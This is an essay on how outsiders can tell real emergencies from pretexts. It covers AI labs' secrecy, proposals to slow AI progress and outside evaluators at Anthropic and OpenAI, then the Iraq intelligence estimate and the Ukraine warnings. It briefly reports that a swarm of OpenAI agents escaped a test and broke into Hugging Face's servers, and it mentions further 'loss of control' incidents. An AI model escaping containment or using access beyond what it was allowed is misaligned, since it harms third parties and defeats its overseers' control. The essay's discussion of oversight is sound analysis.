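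So far, the companies have been more open than Kokotajlo feared about using AI to help build its successors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly said they do this. Outsiders still can't see most of the details, but they know enough to ask about them.

### A government project

The strongest reason for more secrecy is to prevent the theft of a model's weights, since a thief would get the result of years of work and could try to remove the safeguards. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies protected their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China. He predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers into a secure facility. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,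 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI.

This recommendation was public, so the programme would at least have begun as a shallow secret. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't have to imply secrecy. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, made the same comparison in November 2025, and the White House published the order.

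In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that a race for AGI assumes rivals will stand by. They expect a state that feared losing permanently to spy on a rival's project and sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres or power supply. The data centres such a project needs are so large that they are hard to hide from satellites. Rivals could therefore see the project even if the public couldn't inspect it, and it might provoke the attack that its security was meant to prevent.

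A government project could have advantages over a private one. Intelligence agencies know more about stopping spies than most companies do, and Congress and the courts have powers over officials that a company's customers lack. But Congress can't use its powers if it doesn't know about the project, as in the 1940s. Protecting the weights is no reason to hide the project's existence, budget or safety tests from a committee with the right clearances.

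### A dangerous model that everyone knows about

In April 2026 Anthropic used a narrower kind of secrecy when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security, and that biological risks might soon follow.

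Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but the model's existence was public, so other people could argue about who should have it and for how long. The restriction was specifically meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. But Anthropic both judged the danger and chose who got the advantage of early access. A company in that position might exaggerate the danger, though outsiders could check its claims against the flaws the model found.

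### Urgency as a reason to let outsiders in

In September 2026, Amodei went much further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

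Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepted that the economic damage was minimal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. This is an urgent warning of a very large disaster, but it isn't a prediction of extinction within a year, and the break-in is only weak evidence that extinction is that close.

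Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

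In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says companies should set voluntary standards while laws are being written, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly. People who make the emergency argument often start from the same premise but conclude that they should answer to nobody for now. Amodei's conclusion makes better sense because a company in a hurry makes more mistakes, and an evaluator already working inside the company can notice them without first holding a hearing.

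Amodei described the commitment as unilateral, but it mainly restricts Anthropic, so it isn't unilateral action in the sense used here. Building the technology is much closer to that sense. Amodei thinks that what his company is making could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, and he says that society must have a say.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks why Amodei should be the one to decide. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slower race could suit the company in front. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

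His objection is strongest against an agreement between companies to limit progress, which could also protect the leaders from competition, and weaker against outside evaluators, who can embarrass a leading company as easily as any other. Amodei has since answered part of the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

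### The rivalry with China

In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits and companies can build it safely. He would limit China's progress by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft.

Fear of a rival therefore limits how much Amodei would slow down, but it doesn't rule out slowing down. As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If Amodei would reject even a pause that China reliably joined, his other two reasons matter more than the rivalry does.

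Governments responded less warmly. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Neither claimed in these remarks that anyone's survival was at stake. Trump argued for speed, and people can want to win a race without believing that losing would destroy them.

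Rivalry can still be used in much the same way as an emergency, because it makes any delay look dangerous. As with the missile gap, someone should check how close the rival is. Romero thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to threaten the American lead. If he is right, companies have time for more safety testing. Even if he is wrong, a close race would be a reason to guard the model weights, but not to hide test results from American legislators.

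### Have the companies kept their word?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already called in January 2026 for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security at the leading companies. The promise to give outsiders access like an employee's was new. On the day Amodei's September essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would offer it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

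Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

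On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to its promise. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, or internal design. Other evaluators get weaker terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

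Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chose METR and METR can only publish what it finds, while a bank doesn't choose its regulator, which can fine it or order it to change. Publicity can hurt a company that is about to sell shares, but the arrangement provides only part of accountability because METR can't impose consequences itself.

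An earlier project shows how much even a cooperative company may withhold. METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, partly with the help of AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the report says that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

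Most of that year came before Amodei's call to slow down, so the report doesn't show that he broke his word. Without METR, though, the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its speed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said that details of what was causing the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a reasonable concern about information hazards. But both reasons support hiding the same facts, so readers can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

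OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside groups, which it called embedded assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for misalignment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. None of the four will primarily check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the evaluators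 in Amodei's plan.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen them. OpenAI has not yet kept the promise Altman made, while Anthropic has mostly kept its own promise with one evaluator.

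OpenAI's assessors were also arriving soon after a dispute about talking to outsiders. In October the company confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says he believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says his work included talking to METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

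Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. A company is entitled to stop employees from giving away its designs. But the researchers had warned colleagues that some possible new designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control. If they were right, an evaluator who isn't allowed to see a model's architecture could miss one of the main reasons to worry about it. Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't provide for access to the architecture either.

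California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that figure in court. If the case goes ahead, a judge can also order the company to hand over documents, which none of its four assessors can do.

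## How can outsiders tell a real emergency from a pretext?

Few outsiders can compel anyone to hand over documents. A voter, a junior legislator or an allied government usually hears about an emergency from someone who knows more than they do and wants their support. Outsiders can still weigh the claim as evidence by asking how much more often people make such claims when the danger is real than when it isn't.

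### What a claim is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of crises are real emergencies, and that leaders claim an emergency in 90 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the others. In 1,000 crises they make 45 true claims and 190 false ones. The chance that any one claim is true is

45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 per cent. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence. The claim makes an emergency almost four times as likely as before, but it is still probably false. Some of the 190 false claims are pretexts and others are honest mistakes, and the calculation treats them alike.

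The result depends heavily on how often leaders make false claims. If they claimed an emergency in only 2 per cent of the other crises, a claim would be about 70 per cent likely to be true. If they did so in 90 per cent of them, a claim would not be evidence of an emergency, and the chance would stay at 5 per cent. A leader with a record of false claims therefore needs to show more evidence than one who has rarely made them. In October 1962, Kennedy sent Dean Acheson to Paris with photographs of the missiles in Cuba. Acheson recalled that President de Gaulle accepted Kennedy's word before looking at them.

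Now suppose independent inspectors examine each claim and confirm 80 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. They confirm 36 true claims and 19 false ones, so a confirmed claim is about 65 per cent likely to be true. If they don't confirm a claim, the chance that it is true falls back to 5 per cent. But inspectors who believe whatever they hear will confirm true and false claims at the same rate, so their approval leaves the chance at 19 per cent.

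### What a refusal means

If honest and dishonest claimants refuse inspection equally often, a refusal is no evidence either way. Suppose instead that, out of 45 true claims and 190 false ones, 20 per cent of those making true claims refuse, compared with 70 per cent of those making false ones. Then 9 true claims and 133 false ones come with a refusal, so a claim whose maker refuses has only about a 6 per cent chance of being true. If the claimant agrees to an inspection, the chance rises from 19 to 39 per cent before the inspection takes place.

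Honest people sometimes have good reasons to refuse an inspection, such as protecting a spy. If they refused more often than liars did, a refusal would count in favour of the claim. So it matters what kind of inspection the claimant refused. An honest official may well refuse to publish an intercepted message, but he has much less reason to keep it from a judge or a few legislators with security clearances. A refusal is the strongest evidence against the claim when outsiders have offered the least damaging inspection that could still expose a false one.

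People who sincerely but mistakenly believe there is an emergency will probably agree to an inspection as readily as people who are right, so agreeing is better evidence that someone is honest than that the emergency is real.

### Signals that a dishonest leader would avoid

Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, argue that legal scholars worry too much that the public will trust a bad president and too little that it will distrust a good one. They define a well-motivated president as one who chooses the policies that voters would choose if they knew what he knows. Such a president can't prove his good intentions by describing them, because a president who only wants power would claim the same intentions.

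He needs to do something that would cost a badly motivated president more. If being believed is worth B to either kind of president, an action separates them when

cost to the well-motivated one < B < cost to the badly motivated one

Posner and Vermeule suggest that George W. Bush could have appointed an independent commission on Iraqi weapons before the war and publicly promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence of them. A president whose only aim was to remove the weapons would risk little by promising this, since he would have no reason to invade if there were none. But if he wanted the war regardless, the promise might force him to call it off. He could still break it, but doing so would badly damage him politically.

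Posner and Vermeule also recommend sharing power with people who have different interests. In 1940 Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the army and navy, where they could have exposed any abuse. Before the Gulf War of 1991, George H. W. Bush won support from governments that had nothing to gain from his re-election. A president can also be more believable when he acts against his reputation, as Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, did by visiting China. But a president can't choose his reputation to suit the crisis, and in experiments that Posner and Vermeule cite, doves didn't accept hawkish policies even from a dovish president.

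Some of these signals are weaker than they look. Stimson and Knox already wanted to help Britain, so their support was poor evidence that a sceptic would have agreed with Roosevelt. Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg's support for Harry Truman's policy towards the Soviet Union was better evidence, because Vandenberg had once been an isolationist. But Truman also set out to frighten the public by presenting the Soviet threat as an ideological struggle, which Posner and Vermeule concede may have contributed to the McCarthy era.

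A president usually signals good motives by giving up some control, for example to a commission or to allies. But a commission can be slow, and allies can block a justified war, so a badly motivated president can use these drawbacks as an excuse to avoid both. Posner and Vermeule answer that once people know such signals exist, a president who never uses them looks more suspicious. That is true only if good presidents use the signals more often than bad ones. Posner and Vermeule admit that presidents often decline to give up control for credibility, and that many dictators have been far-sighted enough to give up something now for more power later.

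The larger difficulty is that a president can be honest but wrong. If Bush sincerely expected a commission to find evidence of the weapons, he could have promised to abide by its findings. The commissioners would probably have read the same intelligence he had and might have agreed with it.

### Seven warning signs

Outsiders who get neither an inspection nor a costly signal have to rely on how the claimant behaves. A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in pretexts than in real emergencies, and nobody has measured that for the seven signs below. The signs also overlap. For example, a secret programme tends to have few critics and evidence that nobody can check, so counting these as three separate signs would exaggerate the case against it.

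It is usually better to ask what would have to happen for emergency measures to end than to ask when they will end. An honest leader can often answer the first question even if he can't name a date. No British minister could honestly have said in 1940 when the war would end. A missing end date is still suspicious, because a leader who wants to keep emergency powers has little reason to say when he will give them up. But he can also set a date and keep extending it, as Egypt's governments did with the emergency that began after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and lasted until 2012.

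Secrecy is harder to excuse when officials hide information from their overseers as well as their enemies. But such secrecy doesn't prove that an emergency is a pretext. Kennedy, for example, hid the discovery of real missiles in Cuba from Congress for six days. Hiding information for days is weaker evidence of a pretext than hiding it for years.

Evidence that outsiders can't check deserves less weight, though it may be true and there may be a good reason to withhold it, since publishing a spy's report can get the spy killed. People can also trust evidence too readily because it looks easy to check. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs and played recordings of Iraqi officers to argue that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Viewers could see buildings and trucks but had to take his word for what was inside them, and many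 of his main claims were wrong.

When a leader treats dissent as disloyalty, people who have noticed a mistake may keep quiet. At Los Alamos, an intelligence officer accused the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who wanted to leave the project, of spying, while Klaus Fuchs went on passing secrets to the Soviets. But some opponents do work for the enemy. Before Pearl Harbor, George Sylvester Viereck, a paid German agent, used congressional offices to mail isolationist propaganda. The government could prosecute him without calling every isolationist a traitor.

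Emergency powers that go much further than the threat requires suggest another purpose. The judges in the Belmarsh detention case applied a similar test without seeing the secret evidence. The test is least reliable at the start of a crisis. For example, health officials facing an unknown virus may sensibly quarantine people who later turn out to be harmless.

Someone who benefits from being believed may exaggerate, as the U.S. Air Force had reason to do during the missile gap debate. But people whose job is to look for a danger nearly always benefit from finding one, even when the danger is real. Winston Churchill's warnings about German rearmament helped make him prime minister in 1940, and although he had overestimated the German air force, he was right that Hitler was a threat.

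Outsiders can't tell whether measures will outlast the danger until it has passed, so for a new claim they can only look at the claimant's record, and even that can mislead. Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret until 1974, long after Germany's defeat, but the German threat had been real. A measure that continues after the danger has gone may also be what keeps it away, as when vaccination keeps a disease rare.

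### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In 2002 the Bush administration argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones and might give such weapons to terrorists. In September four senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, though such estimates normally take months. On 4 October, a week before Congress voted to authorise war, they published an unclassified paper on the same subject.

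The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some | Iraq has some and could potentially use them against the American homeland |
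| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium; the Energy Department disagreed | Most specialists thought so; "some" disagreed |
| Unmanned aircraft | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagreed | Most analysts thought so |
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable if nobody stopped Iraq; State Department analysts disagreed | Probable if nobody stopped Iraq |

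Leaving out the dissenters' names mattered because they were the specialists. The Energy Department had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analysing unmanned aircraft. "Most agencies" also overstated the agreement about the tubes. Four agencies had analysed every kind of evidence about them, and they split two against two. The majority came from also counting two agencies that mainly collect intelligence.

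One of the officials who wrote the public paper told the committee that he had removed phrases such as "we judge" for reasons of style, because nobody had decided whose name would be on the paper. But in a similar 1998 paper, the agencies almost never used "we" and still expressed doubt with words such as "probably". Other officials said that they never revealed disagreements between agencies in public, in case Iraq learned which cover story sounded believable. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy in general, but it was a poor one here because the public paper already revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Iraq would have learned little more if the paper had also named the Energy Department.

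The change to the warning about attacks on the American homeland was probably the most misleading. In the classified estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq would attempt such attacks if it feared that an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. The public paper mentioned the danger but left out the condition, so readers couldn't see that the proposed war might provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

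The estimate would still have been wrong with its caveats restored. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, reports the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Haste explains only a little of this. Several analysts complained about the rush, and one said it was why he didn't join the Air Force's dissent. But many said their main conclusions would have been the same with more time, and the committee agreed that haste hadn't caused the fundamental flaws.

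The record doesn't settle whether the claims about Iraq's weapons were a pretext. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treats the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate as suggestive but not conclusive evidence about what had gone wrong. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements, though some of its Democrats disputed this. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason for war everyone could agree on. Officials can believe in a danger and still emphasise it because it helps them get something they want for other reasons.

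Pentagon officials were more eager than the CIA to find links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they prepared a briefing in the summer of 2002 that said the intelligence agencies demanded courtroom standards of proof and underestimated how well Iraq and al-Qaeda were hiding their relationship. They showed this criticism to the defence secretary but left it out when they briefed the CIA, so the agency could not answer it at that meeting.

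### What an outsider could have known

Voters didn't see the fuller text before the war. The White House released an extract in July 2003, and the CIA released another version in June 2004 (National Security Archive, 2004). But even the public paper gave a reason to doubt the urgency, since it predicted an Iraqi nuclear weapon only within the decade. The agencies did warn that Iraq could build one within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, so waiting carried some risk.

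The press had also reported doubts about the tubes in September. Two days before the Senate vote, newspapers published a letter in which CIA director George Tenet wrote that Iraq seemed for the moment to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but might become less restrained if it thought an American attack was inevitable. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee and had read the classified estimate, voted against the war. His vote was useful evidence for voters, though other senators with access to the same estimate voted for the war.

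The best evidence came after the vote, when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, asked for several more months.

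Suppose that an outsider had begun by thinking that Iraq was 80 per cent likely to have hidden chemical or biological weapons, and that inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of finding them by March if they existed. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that they existed would be

(0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 0.62

A nuclear programme needs large facilities, which are harder to hide than chemical weapons. If an outsider had thought a nuclear programme 40 per cent likely, and inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it existed, a search that found nothing would reduce the probability to about 12 per cent. On these invented figures, someone could reasonably have kept believing in the chemical weapons while giving up the nuclear claim, the most frightening part of the case for war.

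Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s misled many people into thinking it was hiding weapons. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had let the doubt continue partly to deter Iran, a reason for refusing inspection that most outsiders hadn't considered.

The seven warning signs gave a mixed result. Congress set no end date for its authorisation of war, and the government cited it as late as 2020 to help justify killing an Iranian general. The government also proposed to overthrow Saddam's regime, a much wider aim than removing weapons, though its supporters could argue that he would otherwise rebuild them. But members of Congress could read the classified estimate, and the agencies had printed their dissents in it. An outsider who counted the signs might have concluded that the emergency was real or that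 it was a pretext. The inspectors' findings were better evidence because they concerned the weapons themselves.

### When the alarm is real

A public that learns to distrust claims of emergency will sometimes distrust a true one. In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. President Clinton responded with missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, three days after he admitted to an affair he had denied. Critics accused him of trying to distract the public from the affair. Posner and Vermeule quote Richard Clarke, Clinton's counterterrorism chief, as saying that this reaction made it harder to get further attacks on al-Qaeda approved. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because the evidence that the bombed factory in Sudan made chemical weapons was weak. But al-Qaeda was a real threat, and three years later it killed almost 3,000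 people in the United States, though nobody can show that more strikes would have prevented this.

A leader can also use false evidence for a real danger. In October 1941, two months after the House of Representatives had extended the military draft by a single vote, Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map showing plans to divide up South America. When reporters asked to see it, he refused, saying that showing it would reveal its source. Historians generally think British intelligence forged it. A reporter who took his refusal as a bad sign would have been right about the map but badly mistaken to conclude that Germany was harmless.

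The American and British warnings about Ukraine are the closest comparison with Iraq, because many of the same agencies gave them. From late 2021, American officials said Russia was preparing a large invasion. On 3 February 2022, a State Department spokesman claimed Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as an excuse. A reporter asked for evidence, and when the spokesman offered only his own statement, the reporter brought up the earlier claims about Iraqi weapons. French military intelligence thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm to be worthwhile, and President Zelensky asked Western leaders not to spread panic, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

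The reporter had identified a real warning sign, but most of the other signs suggested that the emergency wasn't a pretext. The American government wasn't asking for emergency powers or proposing to send its own soldiers to fight in Ukraine. It predicted an invasion within weeks, so everyone would soon know whether it was wrong. Private companies were also publishing satellite photographs of the Russian troops on the border. The photographs couldn't prove what President Putin intended. The French were right that the war would do Russia great damage, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would see this too.

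Zelensky later said that repeating the warnings in public would have cost the Ukrainian economy about seven billion dollars a month. That was a serious reason for caution, but some people who might have left stayed in towns that Russian troops soon occupied. Ukraine's parliament approved a state of emergency only on the day before the invasion.

How much doubt is too much depends on what the claimant wants people to do. Let B be what a measure saves if the danger is real, after subtracting its own cost, and C the harm it does if the alarm is false. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the measure is worth taking when

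C / B < p / (1 − p)

At the earlier figure of 19 per cent, the right side is about 0.24, so a measure is worth taking if the harm it would do in a false alarm is less than about a quarter of the harm it would prevent in a real emergency. That can easily justify moving fuel and medicine or telling families where to shelter, even for people who think the warning is probably false, but it would rarely justify an invasion. Shortly before the Russian attack, Ukraine's armed forces moved aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases, which had few drawbacks and saved many of them from the first missiles.
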